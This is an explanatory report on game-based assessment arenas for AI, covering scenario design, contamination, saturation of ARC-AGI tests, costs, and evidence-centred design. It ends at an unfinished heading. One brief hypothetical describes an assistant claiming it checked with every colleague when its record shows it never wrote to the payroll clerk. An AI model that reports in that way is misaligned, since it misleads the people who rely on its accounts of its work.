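# Game-based assessment arenas for AI: design, scoring and validity

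## What a game-based assessment arena is

A game-based assessment arena is a test in which an AI system acts within a game and evaluators score its conduct. The system gets a role, a goal, some information and a list of actions it may take, and it usually plays with other players. In most other AI tests, the system answers a list of questions and evaluators count the right answers.

The same question about a company's leave policy can be used in a fixed test or a game-based one. In the fixed test, an evaluator gives a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) the policy and asks how much parental leave a part-time employee gets in her second year. Every model gets the same question, and it has one right answer. In the game, the model plays an assistant at the company and doesn't have the policy. An employee asks it the same question, and three colleagues each know part of the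 answer: the personnel officer knows the general rule, the payroll clerk knows how the company counts part-time years, and a manager knows about an exception from last spring. The model can send messages, but it has to guess who knows what and answer the employee by the end of the day. It may write to the wrong person, ask too vaguely to get a useful reply, or answer confidently after asking only two colleagues.

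### The basic terms

The question with the policy attached is typical of a *static benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with fixed answers that is the same for every system tested. Static benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but they suffer from contamination (test material in a model's training data) and saturation (scores so near the maximum that they no longer distinguish systems).

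The office with its three colleagues is a *scenario*, a described situation with roles, information, permitted actions and a goal. It becomes an *arena* once somebody makes it playable and scorable to assess a stated ability or quality, the *criterion*. Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, call this the construct. In the office, the criterion might be skill at finding and combining information that several people hold.

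The office counts as a game under the working definition that Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber adopted for testing AI in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011). They define a game as a formal system with rules and a measurable outcome, in which some outcomes are worth more than others and an agent can affect the outcome by acting on full or partial knowledge of the situation. They adapted this from the game scholar Jesper Juul, whose definition also requires a player who exerts effort and feels attached to the result. They dropped the player because a test of machine intelligence can't start by assuming one. Neither definition requires a game to be fun.

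An evaluator cannot directly observe skill at finding information, only messages and a final answer, and has to decide which of these count as evidence. An *indicator* is an observable action or result in play that counts as evidence about the criterion. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) turns a static benchmark into something very close to the office. It takes questions about database tables and distributes the tables among simulated employees in fictitious firms of 2 to 20 people. Some tables are split between two employees. Some employees can only say who else might know, and 9% of the 500 test questions have no answer anywhere in the firm. The indicators include whether the final answer is right, how many messages the agent sent, and whether it contacted the people who held the information. An agent can do well on one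 indicator and poorly on another. With GPT-4 Turbo, a model long since superseded, the agent reached on average 89% of the people it needed, but its answers scored only 54.8 out of 100.

The *harness* is the software between model and game that supplies observations, memory and tools to the model and passes its actions to the game. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 short video games. Its harness pauses play every second, sends the model recent screenshots, the available actions and the model's own notes, and then carries out the model's moves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "evaluation harness" more broadly, for the infrastructure that runs a whole test.

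A *run* is one complete play of a scenario by one system, with its record of observations and actions. Anthropic's engineers distinguish that record from the outcome. In their example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) measures how a model's success on the same tasks changes when it has to work through colleagues. The experiment, run in August 2026, gave eighteen customer-service tasks to four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6. In one arrangement, the model held all the tools and consulted only the customer. In another, it had to go through a single colleague whose powers it knew. In the last, six colleagues each held part of the knowledge and the tools, did not announce what they could do, and never referred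 the model to anyone else. Success was judged the same way throughout, chiefly by the final state of the shop's database. Average success was 0.83 with direct access, 0.74 through one colleague and 0.45 through six. Between one colleague and six, success fell by 63 percentage points for GPT-5.2, about 30 for GPT-5.4 and 11 for each of the two newest models. Eighteen tasks are too few to distinguish the 11-point drops from zero.

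The experiment does not compare a static benchmark with an arena, because even the direct arrangement involves a conversation with a customer. The move to six colleagues also changes several things at once, including the number of people, the lack of referrals and the need to discover who does what. Language models played the colleagues, and in 72 of the 118 failures with six colleagues, the tested model had approached the right one but still lacked a fact it needed. The data don't show whether the cause was a poor question or a poor reply.

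*TeamGym* (2026) separates two of the ways a team of models can lose performance, using cases from law, finance, medicine and software engineering. It compares one model that has every key fact with a team that has the same facts divided among its members, which measures the loss from communication. It then buries each member's facts in longer source material, which adds the loss from having to find them. Psychologists have long studied the same problem in people with the hidden profile, a task in which no member can reach the right decision alone but the group can by pooling what it knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) turns the hidden profile into a benchmark for groups of language models and allows comparison with human groups on the same tasks.

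### Three things called an arena

In AI evaluation, "arena" often means a place where models play matches, and the basic result is who won. *TextArena* (2025) offers 74 text games for one or more players, in which models can face each other or people. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* introduced Kaggle Game Arena for head-to-head play in strategic games.

"Arena" is also the name of a voting site, which was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena before taking its current name in January 2026. A visitor types any request, sees two anonymous answers side by side and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to produce a public ranking. It sets no scenario, the models do not interact, and each visitor decides what "better" means.

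An assessment arena is a scenario built to assess a stated criterion. This report covers such scenarios, including matches between models when they serve the assessment, for example when the criterion is negotiating skill and the other party is a second model.

Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish three kinds of evaluation in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*. Tests with reference answers give the evaluator control over the task. Voting brings in real users with their own purposes but reduces control and repeatability. They argue that dialogue games allow both control and interaction. One of their games is the party game Taboo, in which a model describes a word without using it or certain related words, and a partner has to guess it. A program called the Game Master relays messages between them. Nobody has to write reference answers in advance, because the rules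 determine whether a clue is legal and whether a guess is correct.

They also distinguish the game (Taboo), the game instance (Taboo with "ugly" as the target word) and the experiment (a collection of instances). This matters because a score on one instance is weak evidence of performance on the game, and performance on any one game is weak evidence of an ability.

### From the imitation game to Animal-AI

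Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game has most of the parts of a game-based assessment arena, including roles, permitted actions and a goal. A machine converses with human judges and succeeds if they take it for a person. The judges' mistake is the only indicator. The game has a poor reputation as a measure. Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* reports that Turing never meant it as a serious measure of progress, and that the entrants in later Turing Test competitions arguably showed no real advance in AI.

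Chess lasted longer as a yardstick. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* quotes three prominent researchers who in 1958 called it "the intellectual game par excellence" and thought that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect. Chess was also practical, partly because it had a large stock of recorded games and a rating system for players. In 1967 the program MacHack Six beat a human in an official competition. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which searched up to 330 million positions per second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

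That victory measured skill at chess. According to Schaul and colleagues, progress on chess did not produce methods for real-world problems, although people had argued that it would because the game is so complex. Volz and Naujoks (2020) argue more generally, in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, that games do not map clearly to abilities, because most games require several abilities together. They recommend starting with the ability of interest and then choosing enough different tasks that it is the only ability they all require.

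One response to Deep Blue was to stop announcing the game in advance. In the General Game Playing Competition, held since 2005, programs meet unseen variants of board games, so their programmers can't build in a winning strategy. A later competition did the same with video games, using ten new ones known only to the organisers. Schaul and colleagues gave the idea a theoretical footing. They started from a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which defines the intelligence of an agent π as

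$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}(\pi)$$

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. The score adds up performance over every environment in the set E, with more weight on simpler environments. K is not computable in general, so Schaul and colleagues proposed a computable measure of complexity, a time limit, and a sample of games in place of all possible environments. As the formula shows, any overall game score depends partly on which games are chosen and how they are weighted.

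Ying and colleagues continue this line of research with adaptations of popular phone and computer games. In February 2026 they reported that the best of seven models averaged 8.5% of the median human score, with two minutes of game time per game. This result applies to models from that winter, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Testing an AI on a wide range of games measures its generality, but doesn't show which ability it lacks when it fails. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) drew on animal psychology to address this. They observed that most AI challenges set a task without identifying the skill it requires, whereas animal experiments usually start from the skill and follow three principles. The animal already has the basic functions the task depends on, such as moving about and wanting food. It can't succeed without the skill under study.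 The experimenter removes or controls everything else that might lead to success, such as the smell of food in a maze. The way an animal fails is also informative. For example, a rat that keeps going back down arms of a maze it has already explored is not showing spatial memory.

Animal-AI copies such experiments in simulation, and its test environments are called arenas. Each is a fenced square with realistic physics, where the agent moves around walls, ramps and boxes to reach spheres that stand for food. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version in which the researcher sets a time limit and a pass mark. It also describes a set of 900 tasks. A task on object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight, holds the agent still while a reward drops behind a wall. The agent then has to find it. The organisers of the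 first Animal-AI competition kept the tests secret until the end so nobody could train on them.

### Cooperation instead of victory

Animal-AI puts one agent alone in an enclosure, while chess and Go set a machine against a person. In *Shifting Perspectives on AI Evaluation*, Barbierato and Zamponi (2022) object to judging AI by its victories over people. Chess, Go and poker are zero-sum, meaning that what one side wins the other loses. Few everyday dealings are like that, so skill at winning is weak evidence of how a system will behave when working with people. They would instead judge AI by how well it cooperates with humans, looking at three factors: trust, autonomy (deciding well under uncertainty) and cooperative learning, a term from education for learning in which group members help one another towards a goal.

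The argument rests on three thought experiments, set in a soccer match, on a battlefield and in a restaurant. In a soccer team of humans and robots, human players under time pressure pass to other humans out of habit, and a robot may stop playing if it rates the chance of winning too low. In the restaurant, human waiters may fear for their jobs or leave most of the work to the robots. A win rate against human opponents would not reveal these problems.

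These cases are imagined, and Barbierato and Zamponi leave the numbers to future work. They concede that the old approach has the advantage of an objective result, a win, whereas they expect assessments of cooperation to rely mostly on the subjective judgments of the people taking part. More recent arenas make some of that assessment objective. Their records show whether the employee got the right answer about her leave and whether the assistant bothered the wrong colleagues along the way, but an evaluator still has to ask the colleagues whether they would want to work with the assistant again. Barbierato and Zamponi still see cooperative games, such as the card game Hanabi, as an inexpensive way to study cooperation, but they warn that such games simplify working life considerably.

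### Reliability and two kinds of validity

*Reliability* is how consistent a score is across repeated runs or comparable scenarios. A language model may write to payroll first in one run and to the manager first in the next, so a single run of the leave scenario is little evidence of how it usually behaves. When Hsu and Lu split their eighteen tasks into random halves, the two halves ranked 5 out of 6 pairs of models in the same order on average, but chance alone matched that agreement in 14.5% of splits.

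*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the criterion. A model might do badly in the leave scenario because the simulated payroll clerk gave wrong replies, or do well because the firm's policy resembles one in the model's training data. Neither score would reflect skill at getting information from people, even if it were stable from run to run.

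*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score forecasts behaviour or results outside the test. In the leave scenario, scores have predictive validity to the extent that high-scoring models are also better assistants in real firms, where colleagues take two days to reply and sometimes misremember the policy. Volz and Naujoks want results that carry over to similar games and settings, but they admit that this is hard to guarantee and ask evaluators to at least disclose the known limits.

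## When an arena tells more than a static benchmark

An arena takes longer to build and costs more to run than a list of questions, so an evaluator needs a good reason to choose one. Supporters of arenas argue that models can't succeed at a game through memorisation alone, and that scores don't hit a ceiling when opponents keep improving. They also argue that a game lets evaluators watch how a system explores, deals with others and reaches its result. The ARC-AGI tests, now run by the ARC Prize Foundation, are useful for checking these claims because the first two versions were static puzzles and the third, released in March 2026, consists of games.

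### Contamination

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The foundation scores models on private tasks that differ from one another and from anything on the web, so that a model can't pass by memorising answers.

This defence seems to have failed. ARC tasks give a model grids as arrays of digits, with each digit standing for a particular colour. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code, yet the model's written reasoning correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. It's weaker evidence that the score was inflated, because a model could learn the same code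 from the public tasks without seeing any private ones, and knowing the colours doesn't solve a puzzle.

Training on lookalike tasks is a more serious problem, because it works even if the private tasks stay secret. A developer asks a model to invent tasks in the style of the public ones and solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this loop can produce millions of tasks. If the private tasks are of the same kind as the public ones, the model will have practised on something close to most of them. It can then score well without working out unfamiliar rules, even though the test was meant to assess that ability.

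The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. It has no direct proof, but training on generated tasks clearly works to some extent. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winners of the foundation's 2025 competition openly used such tasks to train a small model and scored 24%, the highest on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

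Arenas have one extra defence against memorisation because the right action depends on what has happened so far. In the leave scenario, a model can't memorise whom to write to if the colleagues know different things in each run. The defence disappears if every run is the same. To show this, the foundation published a program that scores 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human players' moves. The foundation also expects developers to be able to train on lookalike games, as they could with puzzles, so it made the 110 private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different in how they work. Half of the private games still pass through AI companies' servers whenever the foundation tests a commercial model, which carries a small risk of a leak.

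Well-known games offer even less protection against memorization. Google introduced Game Arena partly because it can be hard to tell whether a model is solving a problem or remembering the answer. Yet the arena started with chess, with Go and poker planned, and recorded games and strategy advice for all three are widely available online. Google gives no estimate of how much of a model's play comes from memory.

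One partial remedy is to keep the game and change its content. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, using generated instances instead of a fixed set. Even a model trained on a lot of text about Taboo still has to describe the word it is given. Familiarity with the game itself invalidates a test of adapting to something new, but it's fairly harmless in a test of negotiating, since human negotiators have practised too.

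### Saturation

Static benchmarks saturate. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of scores, ten entries from June to November 2026 all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 also saturated within a year. The best commercial model scored 37.6% in late 2025, according to ARC Prize, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 held out for a few months. Its history on the standard set-up, which gives every model the same minimal interface, runs as follows:

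| Date reported (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The March score comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* and the April score from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. The blogger ddxgz relayed the May score in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, and *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reposted the June announcement. The later scores come from ARC Prize's list, *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and, for December, from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Fable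 5.2 in November.

Scores on the game-based version of ARC-AGI rose from under 1% to over 80% in about nine months, whereas ARC-AGI-1 remained hard from 2019 to 2024. Turning a test into a game therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay hard for long. The comparison doesn't show that games saturate sooner than puzzles, because models also improved faster in 2026 than in earlier years.

Whether ARC-AGI-3 is now saturated depends on the set-up and on which models an evaluator wants to compare. On the standard set-up, the top scores can still improve a little. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that preserves a model's reasoning between moves. Among the smaller and cheaper models in ARC Prize's October list, scores ranged from 0.17% for Mercury 3 Preview to 5.81% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The list doesn't label its set-ups, so small differences between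 scores mean little.

Scores bunched near zero are as uninformative as scores bunched near the maximum. In The Decoder's March figures, Claude Opus 4.6 came third of four models with 0.25%. In the foundation's April table, it came first with 0.50%. One reply to the June announcement asked for the margin of error, since nobody could tell which model was ahead with such low numbers. The human baseline also changed, from the second-best of ten players in The Decoder's account to the median player in ARC Prize's September one. That change can't explain a hundredfold rise in scores, but it's a reason not to read much into small changes along the way.

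#### Do matches avoid the ceiling?

In *ZEROSUMEVAL*, Alyahya, Khan and colleagues (2025) propose matches between models as an alternative to static benchmarks. As the opposing models improve, the game gets harder without any work from the evaluator. They also argue that evaluators mostly want to know which model is better, so a ranking matters more than a raw score.

In some of their games the models even write the test material. In MathQuiz, one model receives a target answer and writes a problem that leads to it. It then has to solve its own problem without seeing the target, which proves that a solution exists, before the opponent tries. A problem copied from training data is a poor choice because the opponent has probably seen it too. (An obscure one might still work.)

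Their experiment is too small to test the larger claim. They matched Llama 3 models of various sizes in chess and debate, and found that larger models generally did better, though in debate a newer model with 70 billion parameters beat an older one with 405 billion. This suggests that matches can separate models of different strength, but it is little evidence of what happens when every player is very good. In a simple game such as noughts and crosses, two perfect players always draw, so matches can have a ceiling too. Cooperative games have no improving opponent. In the dialogue games of Hakimov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 already averaged 88.8 out of 100 across the 30 languages.

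A purely relative scale also doesn't show how strong the players are. When Google launched Game Arena in August 2025, it said that specialised chess programs such as Stockfish would undoubtedly beat every leading language model, so the top-ranked language model could still be a weak player. The scale doesn't show progress either. If every model improves by the same amount, the ratings stay the same, and an unchanged model may drop in the ranking when a strong newcomer joins. To measure skill as well as rank, an evaluator needs a fixed reference, such as an opponent of known strength that plays in every tournament, or a human baseline.

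### Exploration and adaptation

A typical static question contains everything needed to answer it. In ARC-AGI-3, players get no instructions and no stated goal, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions players need the first time they play a game, so aimless exploration lowers it.

Before launch, the people who built the test expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models solved. But in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, running with software that kept its reasoning between moves, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes leading models as almost binary, meaning that once a model understands how a game works, it usually needs about as few actions as a person. Fixed questions couldn't have shown this, because they don't require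 a solver to take actions to find out the rules.

But the count excludes thinking, so a model can consider its next move at great length and still look efficient. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which makes them more predictable than working with colleagues in an office.

Static tests can also assess some kinds of adaptation. ARC-AGI-1 requires the solver to infer a rule it hasn't seen before, and language models did badly at it until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time that pinpointed this advance. A static puzzle is enough when the solver is given the examples and has to find the pattern, but an arena is needed when the solver also has to decide which examples to look for.

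### Other actors

Some static tests imitate a conversation by adding turns, but Hakimov and colleagues point out that the script stays the same whatever the model says. In a dialogue game, a vague clue leads to a wrong guess, which the model then has to deal with.

The best evidence that an arena can reveal more than a static benchmark comes from Hsu and Lu's small customer-service experiment. Having to work through six colleagues hurt the oldest model's performance far more than that of the two newest. An evaluator who tested the same models without colleagues would have missed that difference.

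Every additional actor, including Hsu and Lu's simulated colleagues, is another possible cause of failure. In the dialogue games with a partner, a model plays with a copy of itself, so a low score doesn't show whether it was bad at giving clues or at guessing them. A high score may partly reflect habits that the two copies share and that a human partner would find baffling. Criteria such as negotiating or getting help require another actor, so the evaluator has to include one and control for its effects, but most other criteria are better tested without one.

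### The record of play

An evaluator learns very little from a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, but a game run records the model's observations and actions. ARC Prize publishes replays with its ARC-AGI-3 results, and these replays showed that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game, with notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a version of the test that let it run code, Astra wrote separate programs for navigating a guarded maze, fighting and predicting patrols. Claude Opus 5 had already turned games into algebra in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

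Such a record helps an evaluator work out what went wrong and lets outsiders check a surprising score. However, when GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, the replay showed every move but only part of the model's reasoning, because the software it used passes hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and ARC Prize can't read that reasoning.

Static benchmarks can also produce useful records. The evidence about Gemini 3 and the colour code came from reasoning that the model wrote while solving static puzzles. An arena adds a record of what the model does, so an evaluator can see that the assistant never wrote to the payroll clerk, even if it later says it checked with everyone.

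### What an arena costs

An arena can cost far more to run than a static benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per task on the static ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025, according to ARC Prize. Testing GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting on the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. That is more than two hundred times as much, though the comparison is inexact because the models differ and each game has several levels. ARC Prize paid its human testers far less than it cost to run Astra, about $13 per game attempted plus $5 for each one completed.

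These costs are also hard to predict. Testing Astra with reasoning switched off should have been cheap, but it cost $49,791, presumably because the model made many more moves. In June the foundation spent around $10,000 testing Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%.

Building an arena can also take a lot of engineering. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up its own game studio, wrote a game engine and tested the games on about 500 members of the public. Text-based arenas can take much less work to extend. Hakimov and colleagues adapted their dialogue games to a new language by translating the prompts, the word lists and the rules for reading replies, mostly by machine. Arenas also save work compared with a static benchmark because they don't need reference answers.

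Noise makes game-based testing more expensive, because an early choice can change the rest of a run and tests may need repeating. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 35.2% with no reasoning, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. The difference may be a real quirk of the model or luck in those particular runs. Finding out would require repeating both tests, at $38,000 for one and $50,000 for the other.

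Using matches to rank models multiplies the number of runs needed. In Game Arena, Google plays over a hundred matches between every pair of models. Eight models make 28 pairs, so a full ranking takes more than 2,800 matches. Adding a ninth model takes more than 800 additional matches, whereas adding it to a static benchmark only requires running that model on the questions.

Arena results are also harder to replicate. Anyone with a static benchmark's questions can put them to a new model years later, but a researcher repeating a match needs the same opponent, and companies regularly withdraw old models. Google has solved part of the replication problem by publishing the code for its games and for the software that connects models to them. Outsiders can't repeat a test that uses private games or private questions unless the owner releases them, and releasing them exposes the test to contamination.

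### Choosing the test

An arena is worth its cost when the right next step depends on what the system has to find out or on what someone else does. If the evaluator can include all the relevant information in the question and specify the right answer, a static benchmark will usually give a more precise result for less money. Some evaluations need both, because a failure in the arena could come from missing knowledge or poor conduct.

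| Question | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know the rules on parental leave? | Static benchmark | The answer is fixed and the model needs nobody's help to give it. |
| Did an update damage something the old version could do? | Static benchmark | Cheap repetition of identical questions brings out small changes. |
| Can the model infer a new rule from examples? | Static benchmark with new kinds of task | The examples contain all the necessary information. |
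| Can the model learn how an unfamiliar system works? | Arena with unseen games | The model has to choose what to try. |
| Can the model gather facts that several colleagues hold? | Arena | The replies depend on whom it asks and how. |
| Which of two models negotiates better? | Arena with matches | Each side has to respond to the other; a fixed opponent is needed to judge their level. |
| Why does an assistant fail when it works with colleagues? | Both | Giving it all the facts at once shows whether it could have answered without them. |
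| Does a model play a famous game from memory? | Both | Questions about known strategy test recall; a version with altered rules tests whether it can manage without. |
| Is a model ready for a particular job? | Both, then a trial at work | It may know the rules and still handle people badly, or the reverse. |

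## Turning a criterion into observable behaviour and a human role

A criterion such as "works well with colleagues" can't be observed directly, so the evaluator has to turn it into specific things an AI system might do or fail to do, in a situation that gives the system a reason to do them. If the arena includes a person, the evaluator also has to give that person a role.

Designers of school and university tests have the same problem. *On the Structure of Educational Assessments* (Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond, 2003) describes it as inferring what students can do more generally from observing what they say, do or make in a few circumstances. Its framework for making that inference, evidence-centred design, has since spread to educational games and AI benchmarks.

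### Evidence-centred design

A test designer decides what the result should allow an examiner to claim about the test-taker, what behaviour would be evidence for that claim, and what situation would draw out that behaviour. Mislevy and Riconscente (2005), in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, take this sequence from the psychologist Samuel Messick and turn each decision into part of a design. The student model lists the knowledge, skills or abilities being tested. The evidence model gives the rules for scoring a piece of work and for drawing a claim from the scores. The task model describes the situation, including the materials, the tools and the form the work should take. A fourth part, the assembly model, sets how many tasks the test needs and in what mix.

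They compare the reasoning to a court case. A witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after somebody stole one. That supports the charge, but a friend may have lent the defendant a different red car. A test designer also needs a reason to treat a behaviour as a sign of an ability (the *warrant*) and a list of other explanations to rule out. Suppose an assistant looking for the rules on parental leave writes straight to the payroll clerk, who knows them. The warrant might be that a system with no idea who holds a fact rarely finds the right person at the first attempt. But the clerk may have been the first name in the staff directory, an explanation the designer can rule out by shuffling the directory between runs.

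The same piece of work can be evidence for different claims. An examiner can use an essay on a chemical process to assess writing, by looking at how the paragraphs follow from one another, or chemistry, by checking whether the process is right. Similarly, an evaluator can read the message log from an arena run for tact, thrift or honesty, so the log alone doesn't determine what the arena assesses.

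Mislevy, Oranje and colleagues (2014) applied the framework to games in *Psychometric Considerations in Game-Based Assessment*. Their main example is a version of the city-building game SimCity that assesses systems thinking. Players try to deal with a city's pollution, for instance by bulldozing power plants and building new ones that run on a different fuel. Mislevy and colleagues ask whether a player can win without the ability being assessed, and whether a player can have it and still not win. In any game, if the answer to either question is yes, winning is weak evidence of the ability.

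Mislevy and colleagues also point out that the meaning of an action depends on what the player already knows. Checking a component's output is usually a good move when repairing a hydraulic system, but it's pointless if the player has just seen that no fluid is reaching the component. An indicator therefore has to name the circumstances as well as the action, as in "asked the payroll clerk before answering the employee" rather than just "asked the payroll clerk".

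### From school tests to AI benchmarks

Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) adapted the framework to AI in *Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design* (ECBD). Designers begin with the intended use: which systems the benchmark is for, who will read the results and what those readers should do with them. Five modules follow. The capability module defines what the benchmark measures, and the content module supplies a pool of test items. The adaptation module sets the test conditions, such as the wording of the prompt. In the assembly module, designers choose items from the pool and check whether they provide enough evidence. The evidence module turns responses into scores and combines them.

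For each module, designers have to describe their choice, justify it and support the justification with evidence, using a worksheet of 20 questions. Liu and colleagues filled in the worksheet for three well-known language benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, and found plenty of description but little justification. HELM, for example, reuses BoolQ's yes/no questions from real users to measure social bias, among other things, but its paper doesn't explain why answers to those questions would reveal bias. SuperGLUE treats causal reasoning as part of general language understanding without defining it or saying how the two are connected. When the benchmarks' creators did defend their metrics, they often did so by saying the metrics were standard.

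Three benchmarks are a small sample, and Liu and colleagues read only the papers that introduced them, so they would have missed any justification published elsewhere. They also haven't tested whether designers who use the worksheet build better benchmarks. Designers can still use it to find a missing argument with little effort, before anyone spends money on runs.

The framework also applies to prompts. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats a prompt as a performance task for the model, a task that can miss part of the intended ability or bring in something irrelevant. Arenas face the same risk. If the opening prompt tells the system to be careful about approvals, the run no longer shows whether the system would have considered approvals without being told.

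The five modules describe a system that responds to test items, but none includes a role for a person who answers the system's questions, checks its work or stops it halfway.

### The arena sheet

An arena sheet is a one-page plan that adds the missing person. It has three entries:

- The criterion: the ability or quality, and the conditions under which the system should show it.
- The translation into AI: the indicators, the information the system gets and the actions it may take.
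- The human-machine interaction: who the person is, and what they see, ask, check and can overrule.

The entries only work together, because without a link from the criterion to the indicators, evaluators tend to score whatever is easy to count. If they measure teamwork by the number of messages sent, the model that sends the most messages gets the highest score. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who confuse what they are looking for with the metric that stands in for it can no longer ask whether the metric is a good one. Liu and colleagues found an example of this confusion in HELM, which describes accuracy as an umbrella term for accuracy-like metrics.

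The information and permitted actions can also fail to match the indicators. Suppose one indicator is whether the system seeks approval. If systems have no way to contact a manager, they all fail, and if the software rejects unapproved changes, they all pass. If the rule on approvals is in a file that nobody would think to open, a failure shows only that the system didn't know the rule. But if every document is in the opening prompt, the system has no reason to consult anyone.

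Leaving the person's role undefined causes problems that are harder to spot. A manager who knows the right answer may accidentally reveal it, and the system gets the credit. The same system will get different results with a strict manager than with a careless one. If the manager sees only a final figure, she can't tell whether the system checked anything, so her approval means very little.

### What organisations add to a task

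An arena sheet needs a criterion worth testing, and *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) proposes a family of them. The paper distinguishes technical difficulty from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is for somebody who already has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to find those things, reconcile them or get them from other people. Giving a patient a routine dose of medicine is technically simple, but a nurse can't do it until a physician has ordered the drug and a pharmacist has checked it.

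Drawing on organisation theory, they divide the conditions that make work organisationally difficult into six dimensions. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | How the task depends on other activities | Purchasing can't order parts until the design is final |
| Information structure | Who or what holds the relevant knowledge, and whether sources agree | Two departments have different figures for the same sale |
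| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve, override and oblige | Only a director can sign off a refund above a limit |
| Temporal structure | When and in what order things must happen | The lawyer takes two days to reply and the bid closes tomorrow |
| Incentive structure | Whether people's aims agree, and what they gain or lose by their actions | A salesperson on commission plays down a client's complaint |
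| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | The client halves the budget midway |

Barres and colleagues then looked for these dimensions in 522 prominent benchmarks, which they took from two public indices, award-winning or highlighted conference papers, and the model releases of five AI companies. Only 118 (23%) are presented as testing any of the six, and about half of those cover just one. Fewer still, 81, include a separate result for any dimension. The share has risen from 1 of 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of 129 published in 2026.

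For comparison, they examined 523 conference benchmarks whose titles and abstracts suggested an organisational setting or a game. Of these, 402 (77%) claim at least one dimension. A large gap was expected because they picked this group for looking organisational, but some features are scarce even here. Of the 135 benchmarks that are games without an organisational setting, about three in ten include clashing aims or stakes for the players, and about as many include changing conditions, but only 2 include authority. Across the whole group, 272 benchmarks have the relevant kind of information problem, but colleagues or other members of an organisation hold the knowledge in only 19 of them.

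Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, coded the benchmarks from their papers and had to support every positive label with a quotation. When Barres and colleagues repeated the coding for 40 benchmarks, 94% of the labels for claimed dimensions matched. This shows that the coding is consistent, but the labels could still be wrong, and a benchmark may contain an approval step that its paper doesn't mention. Such errors can't easily explain the gap between 23% and 77%, but they could change counts as low as 2 or 19.

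### A worked sheet: service dates after a merger

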